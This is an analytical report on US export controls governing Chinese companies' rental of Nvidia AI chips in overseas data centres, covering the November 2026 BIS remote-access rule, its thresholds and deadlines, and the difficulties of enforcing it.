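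K3's release made other companies want more chips. A researcher who trains models at a large Chinese technology company told The Information that K3 had started a new arms race in China, and that training frontier models on domestic chips was difficult or impossible. The researcher said those chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and that buyers had to wait several months for them.

Just before the November 2026 rule, a major Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving Nvidia capacity abroad, and smaller developers considered approaching Southeast Asian providers, three people told Reuters (The Business Times, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*, 2026). After BIS announced the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it would limit the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next models, Faisal reports.

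Lau's statement is somewhat credible because an executive has little to gain from telling investors that the company's products will be late. But it is a forecast about the industry, and Lau gave no figure for the delay. Garcia Herrero similarly expects China's main loss from the rule to be training capacity.

### The gap with American models

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies have made every model at the top of the index since 2023, and Chinese models have matched their scores an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from four to 14 months. In another Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gives a rough idea of the more recent gap between American and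 Chinese models, though it leaves out Chinese companies' private models.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that even a gap in months depends on how it is measured. If a Chinese model scores 155 in July, and American models scored 153 the previous December and 158 in February, the Chinese model is seven months behind the lower-scoring American model and five months behind the higher-scoring one. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results avoids having to choose between the two comparisons.

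However one measures it, the gap can't show what the rentals contributed, because other things affected it at the same time:

- **Better methods.** Moonshot says changes to K3's design made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, Tom's Hardware reports. If so, 1,000 chips could do what would previously have taken 2,500.
- **Distillation.** This means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing it secretly with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but did not present evidence that K3 contained the results. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made it possible. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out. If K3's main training took two to three months, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only towards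 the end.
- **Older stocks.** Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking on H800 chips that Chinese companies had bought before the United States banned them in 2023, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). That model beat leading American ones on several tests.
- **Domestic chips.** Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that more Chinese developers are trying them for the earlier stages of training. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it.

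According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel credited Moonshot's small, talented team with making up for much of its shortage of computing, and noted that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad. A company with efficient methods also gets more out of each chip it rents.

These effects are hard to separate in K3's case. An early, unofficial estimate put its score on the trend of earlier Chinese models, so Moonshot's switch to Blackwell produced no obvious jump. But developers have kept to that trend partly by using more computing for each new model, and K3 might have fallen below it if Moonshot had still been using H800s.

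DeepSeek comes closest to showing what a Chinese company could do without renting chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was training its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans, and it has been one of the country's leading developers. But few other companies had such a stockpile, and DeepSeek has allegedly since used smuggled Blackwells. Chinese companies could evidently train strong models without renting abroad. Rental probably affected how many companies could train such models, how often they could release new ones and what they paid.

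### Allegations of military use

The most specific allegation about a tenant concerns Alibaba, which co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. The lab has strong ties to China's military, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. The lab's director, Wang Jian, built Alibaba's cloud business and was once Alibaba's chief technology officer.

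In the same investigation, five people told the newspaper that a Megaspeed subsidiary had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Reuters has since seen Megaspeed records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including deals with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

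Connecting the chips in Johor to military work would require evidence that the lab used them, or a model Alibaba had trained on them, for a military project. The New York Times said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips had gone from Alibaba to the lab. Alibaba calls the allegations "groundless" and denies doing any military work.

On 24 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List along with several Megaspeed companies. It cited the risk that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users or uses, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Because the listing is based on a judgement about risk, it does not establish that Alibaba supplied computing to the military.

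There is better evidence that Chinese military organisations want Nvidia chips. Wirescreen, a software platform, analysed six years of procurement records and concluded that the People's Liberation Army had openly tried to acquire restricted American technology, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China's military did not rely on the company's chips. Both claims could be true, because the military may have sought chips without receiving them.

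C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) describes a Wire China investigation that found that Nvidia's partners in China had supplied organisations linked to the military.

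All of this evidence concerns hardware that buyers in China sought or obtained. Those buyers had reasons not to rent in Malaysia. A military laboratory that uses a foreign company's computers for secret work risks exposing that work to the company, and possibly to American investigators. Rented chips are also poorly suited to autonomous weapons, as Tan notes. But these reasons apply less to ordinary research on subjects such as logistics or translation, and a laboratory could hide its identity by renting through a commercial company.

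One critic of chip sales argued that Chinese companies that already break export controls cannot be expected to obey a ban on helping the military, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. A cloud provider could cut off a tenant that broke the ban, but only if it knew what the tenant was working on.

The Chinese army could also benefit without using rented chips. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained one of them in Johor, a military laboratory could download the model and run it on chips in China, and checks on the data centre's tenants would not reveal this. The American armed forces and everyone else could download it too, so it would give the Chinese army less of an advantage than a model that no one else could use.

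## How the November 2026 rule on remote access works

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits the computing power Chinese companies can rent by placing two licence requirements on the chips. The first covers chips for any data centre outside the United States that will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The second covers chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's tenants are, unless the buyer is American. Both requirements can apply to a shipment to Johor, Malaysia.

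The rule is 132 pages long, partly because it also tightens the checks on companies that design advanced chips and have them made elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In it, BIS calls AI "super intelligence", a term from an executive order.

### Why BIS licenses the chips and not the rental

BIS had long advised that supplying computing power was not an export, and Congress has not enacted the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency control the rental of computing power. BIS therefore used its existing authority to write an end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR, which requires a licence for a chip based on how a data centre will use it.

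Suppose a Malaysian neocloud orders 1,000 B200s from a server maker and has promised them all to a developer in Shanghai. The server maker needs a licence before it ships any of them. The developer does not apply for one, and its engineers do not export anything when they log in. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a useful summary of the rule's effect but not of how it works.

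The control applies only when a chip is exported from the United States or moved between two foreign countries, so it does not cover data centres in the United States. BIS writes that it covers data centres "wherever located", but shipping a chip from a Taiwanese factory to Virginia meets neither condition. A Chinese company can still rent Blackwells in Virginia without a licence under this rule. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that rental, and in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) list the bill among the legislation they think is coming.

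Whether the rule covers a data centre depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A data centre in Japan with a large Chinese tenant is covered, and so is one in Malaysia with a large Iranian tenant. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Some early coverage got this wrong, including Johnson's, which said the new restrictions apply to data centres in countries under U.S. arms embargoes, of which there are more than 20.

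### Covered chips and the exporter's knowledge

Section 744.24 covers more than Blackwell chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to the chips and computers in categories 3A090 and 4A090, which include the older H100 and H200, but not to high-bandwidth memory on its own. It also applies to equipment that contains equally powerful chips but that BIS classifies mainly by its encryption functions. Otherwise, an exporter could have argued that a server belonged in a different category. Associated software and technology are covered as well.

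The exporter needs a licence only if it has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre of this kind. A server maker could not plausibly deny knowing if its customer's only tenant was in Shanghai. The denial would be more plausible if the customer had dozens of tenants and the Chinese one had rented through a Singaporean shell company with convincing papers.

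To discourage exporters from staying ignorant, BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence". They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in China and the other listed countries, which is broader than the headquarters test. A tenant based in Singapore with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder may not count as Chinese, but the provider still has to find out about the shareholder. BIS calls these checks part of complying with the control, so it is unclear whether BIS could penalise a provider for poor checks alone if no Chinese company was renting.

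The rule also restricts an exemption for foreign products with little American content. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. Suppose a company in South Korea builds a $100 million data-centre module containing $20 million of controlled American equipment and sells it to a provider in Japan. Before the rule, the module might have needed no licence, because the American share is only 20 per cent. Morrison Foerster explains that companies now cannot rely on this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

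### Counting to 12 million

BIS regards computing power as significant if its aggregate TPP exceeds 12 million. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so a Chinese company can use up to 333 of them without triggering the requirement.

Tenants usually rent whole servers or racks, which lowers the practical limit slightly:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the threshold | Most complete servers or racks |
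|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 757 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| GPU in a GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 |

Three hundred of the GB200's GPUs add up to exactly 12 million, which is within the limit because the threshold is "greater than 12,000,000", according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

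Forty-one B200 servers are a small amount of equipment for a data centre. They would draw about 590 kilowatts before cooling, well under 1 per cent of the power of a 100-megawatt site. At the price per chip in ByteDance's Malaysian plan, they would cost about $23 million.

BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The threshold is fairly tight for training. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 333 B200s would take about four months to match the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and about 16 months to match the estimate for Kimi K3. The threshold restricts running a finished model less. A tenant could run 41 copies of a trillion-parameter model, one per server, without a licence, which is enough for a modest commercial service.

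TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a tenant uses the chips. A company that rents 1,000 B200s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 333 for a year does not, even though it gets about 17 times as much computing.

It is less clear whose chips a provider has to add together. Suppose two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 B200s in the same building, for a TPP of 7.2 million each and 14.4 million together. BIS's description of the control refers in one place to computing for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries and in another to computing for "an entity" headquartered there. The first wording suggests that the provider should add up the chips of all its Chinese tenants, and the second that it should count each tenant separately. A cautious provider would use the combined figure, because if tenants were counted separately, a data centre could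 fill up with Chinese tenants renting 333 chips each and never need a licence for remote access.

### Linked data centres

Providers also have to add up chips in different buildings if the data centres are linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents a Chinese company 200 B200s at each of two sites needs a licence if the sites are linked, because the total is then 14.4 million, but not otherwise.

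The distance between data centres does not seem to matter. Chinese companies use large Malaysian data centres from Johor to Senawang, a town in another state, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. An operator with a site in each place would have to examine how its network works.

That examination could be difficult, because cloud providers routinely connect their data centres. Many keep a second copy of customers' data at another site in case of fire or a power cut. As Morrison Foerster words the definition, linked facilities do all three things, so backup copies alone should not count if the sites never share computing work. But an operator that also moves customers' jobs from a busy site to a quiet one would find it hard to deny that its sites are linked.

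Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. An operator might put its Chinese tenants in one building, with its own network and no automatic transfer of work. The chips there would be easier to count, but the operator would lose some of the flexibility that makes a large cloud efficient. The firm also singles out the threshold and the method for adding up sites as subjects for public comment.

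### When a data centre changes tenants

If the control applied only when the chips were shipped, a neocloud could easily avoid it by importing 1,000 B200s for Malaysian banks, waiting a month and renting them to a company in Shanghai. BIS therefore requires a separate licence for the later change of customer.

A change in how a chip is used can count as an in-country transfer even if the chip never moves. Under section 744.24, a switch from a permitted use to supplying Chinese companies above the threshold requires a licence. BIS puts this duty on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer, even if they took no part in the original sale. The server maker is not responsible for the change if it had no knowledge of the plan when it shipped the chips.

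A tenant can also trigger the requirement by renting more chips. Suppose the neocloud rents the Shanghai company 250 B200s, with a combined TPP of 9 million. If the tenant asks for 100 more, the neocloud needs a licence before it agrees, because the total would rise to 12.6 million.

Here BIS comes closest to regulating the rental itself, which fits awkwardly with its older advice. If a tenant does not receive the chips it uses remotely, a change of tenant should not normally transfer them to anyone. BIS could argue that the end use has changed even though the end user has not. But if every new tenant brought a new end use, a Malaysian neocloud would need a licence under the separate country requirement each time it replaced one local customer with another, which BIS probably did not intend.

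### Recommendation systems

The remote-access requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

This exception matters a lot to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Chinese online shops with customers in Southeast Asia. If ByteDance rents 2,000 B200s in Johor only to recommend videos to TikTok users, the provider should not need a remote-access licence, even though the chips' combined TPP is six times the threshold.

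The difficulty is that a company can use the same chips for other work. It might run recommendations on its 2,000 chips during the evening, when most people are watching, and train a language model on them overnight. Some companies also build recommendation systems from the same kind of neural network as chatbots, so a provider that looked only at the pattern of computation might not be able to tell them apart. The provider would have to rely on the tenant's word or inspect the tenant's software more closely, which cloud providers generally say they do not do.

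Mixed use also raises the question of whether exempt chips count towards the limit. If ByteDance used 2,000 chips for recommendations and another 200 for a language model, the 200 would have a TPP of 7.2 million, which would keep the provider within the limit. Counting all 2,200 would put it far above. Excluding the exempt chips seems more consistent with BIS's reason for the exception. Morrison Foerster raises the related question of how the exception interacts with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

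### The separate requirement for five countries

The second licence requirement is based on destination. It covers advanced chips sent to or transferred within Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers chips there more likely to be diverted. The requirement is in section 742.6, so it applies regardless of what the exporter knows about the end use. It also has no threshold like the one for remote access. Even a single B200 server for medical research at a Malaysian university needs a licence, unless an exception applies.

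Under the exclusion for American buyers, an exporter does not need a country licence if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter still has to report the transaction. A Singapore-based data-centre operator owned by an American investment firm may qualify through its parent. If the firm then sold the operator to a Malaysian buyer, later shipments would presumably need licences.

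The exclusion does not apply to the remote-access requirement. An American cloud company can receive Blackwells in Johor without a country licence, but it still needs a remote-access licence if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to ByteDance. The following examples each involve 1,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of 36 million, and assume that the tenants rent all of them for work other than recommendations.

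| Provider and tenants | Country licence | Remote-access licence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud in Johor, Malaysian tenants | Yes | No |
| Malaysian neocloud in Johor, one Chinese tenant | Yes | Yes |
| American cloud company in Johor, one Chinese tenant | No, if the exporter reports the shipment | Yes |
| Japanese cloud company in Osaka, one Chinese tenant | No | Yes |
| American cloud company in Virginia, one Chinese tenant | No | No |

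A Chinese company cannot avoid the control by moving from Malaysia to a close American ally. In the fourth example, the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's reported contract in Japan have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that if a government tolerates evasion of the rule, the United States might restrict imports from that country or downgrade its status under the export controls. BIS could put individual companies on the Entity List as well.

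### How BIS will decide on applications

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, with no presumption for or against the applicant. It could therefore approve a large rental for one Chinese company and refuse a smaller one for another.

A Chinese group that wants to buy the chips still faces the presumption of denial in BIS's January 2026 licensing policy (Federal Register, 2026). Its Singaporean subsidiary should expect a refusal if it asks to buy 1,000 B200s, while a Japanese neocloud that asks to buy the same chips and rent them to the group has at least some chance of approval. The rule preserves part of the old distinction between owning and renting, although BIS says the rule is meant to bring the two into line.

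How much this difference matters depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses its discretion. BIS says the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and an applicant with a harmless commercial tenant could cite that. But BIS could still refuse almost every application after reviewing each one individually.

### The deadlines

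BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. BIS can still change the threshold or the definitions after it has read the comments. The main dates are:

- **19 November 2026:** The rule was published and took effect.
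- **21 December 2026:** Qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November have to be completed by this date, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The period is 30 days, but the thirtieth day is a Saturday.
- **19 January 2027:** Public comments are due. The sixtieth day is the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday, which explains the extra day.
- **17 February 2027:** Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence if they want to continue.

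The 90-day grace period before the February deadline applies only to existing services. It does not cover a server maker with an unfilled order on 19 November, or a data centre whose Chinese tenants crossed the threshold after that date. Johnson, however, describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales to get licences.

A provider must obtain the licence, not just apply for it, by the deadline. The EAR's general limit for deciding on an application is also 90 days, and time BIS spends waiting for more information may not count towards it. A provider that spent December working out who owned its tenants might therefore still be waiting for an answer on 17 February.

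BIS is vague about the penalty for missing the deadline. It says these data centres will "face future export restrictions", which sounds like a threat to cut off new chips rather than a fine for using existing ones. That would make sense, because the chips arrived before the requirement existed and the service can continue without anyone shipping or transferring them. The threat is serious for a neocloud that plans to expand, but matters much less to an operator that has all the chips it wants and expects to close in a few years.

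### INF Tech and ByteDance under the rule

INF Tech's rental in Jakarta is one of the smaller reported deployments, but at about 92 million TPP it is well above the threshold. Indosat's 32 racks were in Indonesia long before the rule, so Indosat does not need a licence for their delivery. If INF Tech is still using all of them, Indosat needs a licence by 17 February. Instead of getting a licence, it could presumably cut INF Tech back to four racks and rent the other 28 to customers with no Chinese parent, as long as it has no other Chinese tenants whose chips would count towards the threshold.

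ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia is much larger, at 120 times the threshold if the hardware consists of GB200 racks. Different parts of the plan now fall under different provisions:

1. Racks that ByteDance was already using on 19 November come under the 90-day deadline, because even the $100 million worth of hardware that Aolani was operating in March could have exceeded the threshold.
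2. Racks on their way to Malaysia that day could still arrive by 21 December, if they met the conditions.
3. Racks that had not yet left the factory need a remote-access licence. They also need a country licence, unless Aolani has an American parent.

The server maker, Aivres, would have trouble claiming not to know who the racks were for, since newspapers around the world had reported ByteDance's plan. Without a licence, Aolani could supply ByteDance with at most 300 of the chips, less than 1 per cent of the number planned. The recommender exception would probably not help much, because ByteDance reportedly wanted the cluster for AI research and development and for serving its customers.

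### Tenants that use several providers

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting 300 B200s from each of five unrelated neoclouds. Each provider would supply a TPP of 10.8 million, which is within the limit. In total, the company would have 1,500 chips with a TPP of 54 million, four and a half times the limit.

BIS counts the computing power at one data centre or across linked ones, not everything a tenant rents. Five data centres with different owners and no shared network would normally be counted separately. But the tenant might link them itself, using software that splits one training run among them. BIS could then argue that they were sharing resources as a unified whole, since the definition includes digital links. The providers could reply that they had linked nothing and could not have known what the tenant was doing elsewhere. Their lack of knowledge would probably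 protect them, unless the tenant had told them about the other contracts or asked for a fast direct line to a competitor's building.

Slow connections between buildings make it inefficient to split a training run across sites. Serving users is far easier to split, because the company could run separate copies of its model at each site and send each user to whichever one was free. The chips at different sites wouldn't need to exchange data. The threshold therefore restricts training new models abroad more than running finished ones.

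The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access", so a neocloud cannot avoid it by renting chips to a Singaporean company that it knows will sublet them to a developer in Shanghai. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the Singaporean company runs its own model on the chips and sells the answers to Chinese businesses. Those businesses benefit from the computing but don't control it and can't use it to train their own models. A broad reading of "indirect" might still include them, which would require many ordinary software companies to count their Chinese customers.

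The rule could also affect Chinese companies that own data centres abroad and still run chips bought without a licence, as BIS (2026) allowed genuine operators to do in its May guidance. If a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary runs 1,000 such B200s for engineers at its parent in Shanghai, it appears to be supplying computing to a Chinese company above the threshold and would need a licence by 17 February. The subsidiary could argue that a company using its own computers is not providing access to anyone. But if that argument succeeded, the November rule would be more lenient towards a Chinese group that bought its chips without a licence than towards one that lawfully rented them.

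## Whether the controls can be enforced

BIS can count the Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre fairly reliably if the operator and the Malaysian government let its inspectors in. It is harder to find out who controls a tenant, what a seller knew and what the tenant used the chips for. Most of the companies that have this information are outside the United States, so the strongest action BIS can take against them is to refuse them more chips. BIS had that power long before November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department and others had wanted for months to use it against Megaspeed, but the decision was the Commerce Department's.

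### Staff and money

BIS is small for what it has to do. Its roughly 600 employees write the rules, decide on licences for every kind of controlled product and investigate violations. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth about ten times its annual budget.

About a dozen export control officers work from American embassies and consulates. They carry out many of BIS's end-use checks, which number somewhat more than a thousand a year worldwide and cover goods from aircraft parts to chemicals. In 2025 a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS can also send agents from the United States, but a visit to a data centre in Johor depends on Malaysia's consent.

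The November rule adds to BIS's workload by requiring it to decide on applications for most shipments of advanced chips to non-American buyers in five countries, and on applications from data centres that want to keep their Chinese tenants after 17 February. The Remote Access Security Act would add more, and the version the House passed authorises no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

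### Finding the owner behind a tenant

A provider can look up a Singaporean tenant's shareholders in the company register. If the shareholder is a Cayman Islands company, the public records there usually won't show who owns it. The provider then has to ask the tenant, which may lie or name someone who holds the shares on another person's behalf. Alibaba reportedly used a Singaporean shell company under a Cayman Islands entity.

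The size of the rentals makes these checks easier. A tenant needs at least 334 B200s to exceed the rule's threshold, which would cost about $8.8 million a year at $3 per chip per hour. Few companies spend that much on computing. If the tenant is a few months old and has no products or staff, the provider has good reason to ask where the money comes from. The provider may also want a deposit or a guarantee before ordering the hardware, and the company that gives the guarantee is often the real customer.

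The U.S. government can also investigate through payment records, without relying on the provider. Dollar transfers usually pass through American banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. The Treasury and BIS have asked banks to look for signs of export-control evasion. A tenant can avoid this scrutiny by paying in another currency.

Ownership checks work less well against a genuine company that rents chips for itself and quietly sublets some of them, because its accounts, staff and shareholders would look normal. The provider might notice engineers logging in from China, but those engineers can route their connections through another country.

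A bank's home regulator can revoke its licence or fine it heavily for neglecting customer checks. No local regulator examines a Johor neocloud's customer files for Chinese owners, so the neocloud will probably check its customers as carefully as its chip suppliers and lenders demand.

### Proving what a seller knew

To penalise a server maker under the remote-access requirement, BIS has to show that it had knowledge of the Chinese tenant.

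BIS can make it harder for companies to claim ignorance. In May 2025 it published a list of warning signs for chip exporters, such as a buyer that cannot show it has the electricity and cooling to run the servers. An exporter that ignored one of these signs would find it hard to argue that nothing seemed wrong. Under many of its end-use controls, BIS can also notify a company in writing that sales to a particular customer need a licence, after which the company can't say it didn't know.

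In Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where Chinese companies have rented most, BIS can often fall back on the separate country requirement, which applies whatever the exporter knows. If a server maker ships Blackwells to a Malaysian neocloud without a licence, BIS needs to prove only the shipment and the missing licence. For a shipment to Japan, which the country requirement doesn't cover, BIS would have to show what the server maker knew about the neocloud's tenants.

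A criminal conviction requires proof of a wilful violation and carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The best evidence usually comes from inside the company. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have text messages and a contractor who pleaded guilty. To get similar evidence from a seller in Taiwan or Singapore, they would need help from the authorities there.

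### Counting chips on site

An inspector can detect a large diversion of chips without examining every server, by checking a random sample, but is likely to miss a small one. Suppose a data centre should contain 500 racks and the operator has secretly sent 50 of them to China. The inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list and asks to see those racks. The chance that all 30 are present is about 0.9^30, or 4 per cent, so the inspector has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only five racks are gone, that chance falls to about 27 per cent.

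The inspector also has to check that the machines are real. The Super Micro defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas. An inspector could detect replicas by having each selected server run a short program and identify itself with a secret key built into the chip, which a replica would not have.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for by moving things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal training, recommends random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. This is sensible, but a foreign officer usually has to arrange a visit with the host government, and anyone told in advance could warn the operator. Even a surprise visit only shows where the chips were that day.

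### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification could fill the gaps between inspections. The usual proposal has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, a reply that takes *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

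A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light does in the cable, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip has not gone to China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy or the signal may have taken an indirect route. The landmark can repeat the test, since one fast reply is enough.

This method has several weaknesses:

- **Stolen keys.** A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can leave a small computer in Johor to answer for it.
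- **Silence.** A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. It could be in a warehouse or in China, and someone would have to go and look.
- **Short distances.** Johor, Singapore and Batam are so close together that small delays in the network can hide which of them a chip is in. The method could miss an unlicensed move from Malaysia to Indonesia.
- **Remote access.** A chip in Johor passes the test even if its only user is in Shanghai.

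The last weakness matters most for the November rule. Location checks can show that chips rented to Chinese companies have stayed where they should be, which can support the argument for renting to them, but the checks can't enforce a limit on how many chips a tenant uses.

People disagree about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100.

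The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said Nvidia representatives' reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

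The two positions do not quite contradict each other. A prototype shows that the method can work on a few chips, but not how often it would fail across several hundred thousand of them, in buildings with different networks and security rules. If one chip in a thousand failed its daily check for innocent reasons, a cluster of 36,000 would produce 36 false alarms a day. Repeating the check would remove many of these, but not those caused by a firewall that blocks the landmark altogether.

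Nvidia has developed its own location software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software estimates a chip's location partly from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia would offer it first for Blackwell, which has better security features than earlier chips. An honest data centre could use the software to reassure Nvidia and BIS, but installation is optional, so a smuggler would leave it off. It would be much more useful for enforcement if suppliers sold only to customers who agreed to run it.

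### Measuring what a tenant uses

To apply the threshold, a provider has to know how many chips of each type a tenant can use. A neocloud that rents out whole servers already tracks this for billing.

Shared services are more complicated because the number of chips a customer uses can vary. Suppose a provider runs 5,000 B200s as one pool and sends each customer's jobs to whichever chips are free. A Chinese customer might use 200 chips on average, for a total processing performance of 7.2 million, which is below the limit. When demand from other customers is low, it might use all 5,000, for a total of 180 million. The provider could prevent this by capping that customer at 333 chips in its scheduling software, which would also leave a record that an inspector could check.

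BIS cannot see these records directly. The EAR generally require companies to keep documents on exports and transfers for five years, but it is less clear that this covers a neocloud's daily usage logs, and a BIS subpoena has little force in Malaysia. BIS can require regular usage reports as a condition of a licence, but that doesn't cover operators that haven't applied for one, which are the ones that most need watching.

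Electricity use is a rough check on an operator's reports. Suppose a building holds 4,000 B200s and the operator says its tenants are using 1,300 of them. Those 1,300 would draw at most about 2.3 megawatts before cooling. If the servers' meters show 7 megawatts, nearly all the chips are running and the operator has left most of the use out of its report. The meters can't show whether the unreported customers are Chinese.

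Checking what the chips are used for is even harder, and a provider has to know this to apply the exemption for recommendation systems. More detailed monitoring would help, but according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act would delay it until after a feasibility study.

### Refusing future chips

BIS would struggle to collect a $50 million fine from a Malaysian neocloud that broke the rule but had no property in the United States. Courts in Malaysia and Singapore follow the common-law principle of not enforcing another country's penal laws. Extradition is also unlikely, because it generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and renting computers to a Chinese company is not a crime in Malaysia.

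BIS can instead put the neocloud on the Entity List. Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese server makers would then need a licence to sell it anything subject to the EAR, including spare parts. Even if American courts can't reach the neocloud, they can reach these suppliers, which it depends on. The suppliers have far more to lose by selling without a licence than by losing one customer, because BIS can fine them and, if they are foreign, cut off their access to American technology.

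The threat of losing access to future chips is strongest against an operator that wants to grow. Its customers will expect newer chips in a year or two, and its lenders are counting on the rent those customers pay. Loan contracts often require the borrower to comply with export controls, so being added to the Entity List could also lead a bank to demand repayment. BIS is relying on operators' need for new chips when it threatens to restrict future exports to data centres that miss the February deadline.

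The threat of blacklisting matters much less to a shell company set up for a single purchase. By the time BIS blacklists it, the chips are gone and the owners can register another company. Operators that do not plan to expand also have less to fear, although they would have trouble with repairs. BIS would hesitate to blacklist a very large operator, because that would hurt the operator's other customers and American investors as well as its Chinese tenants.

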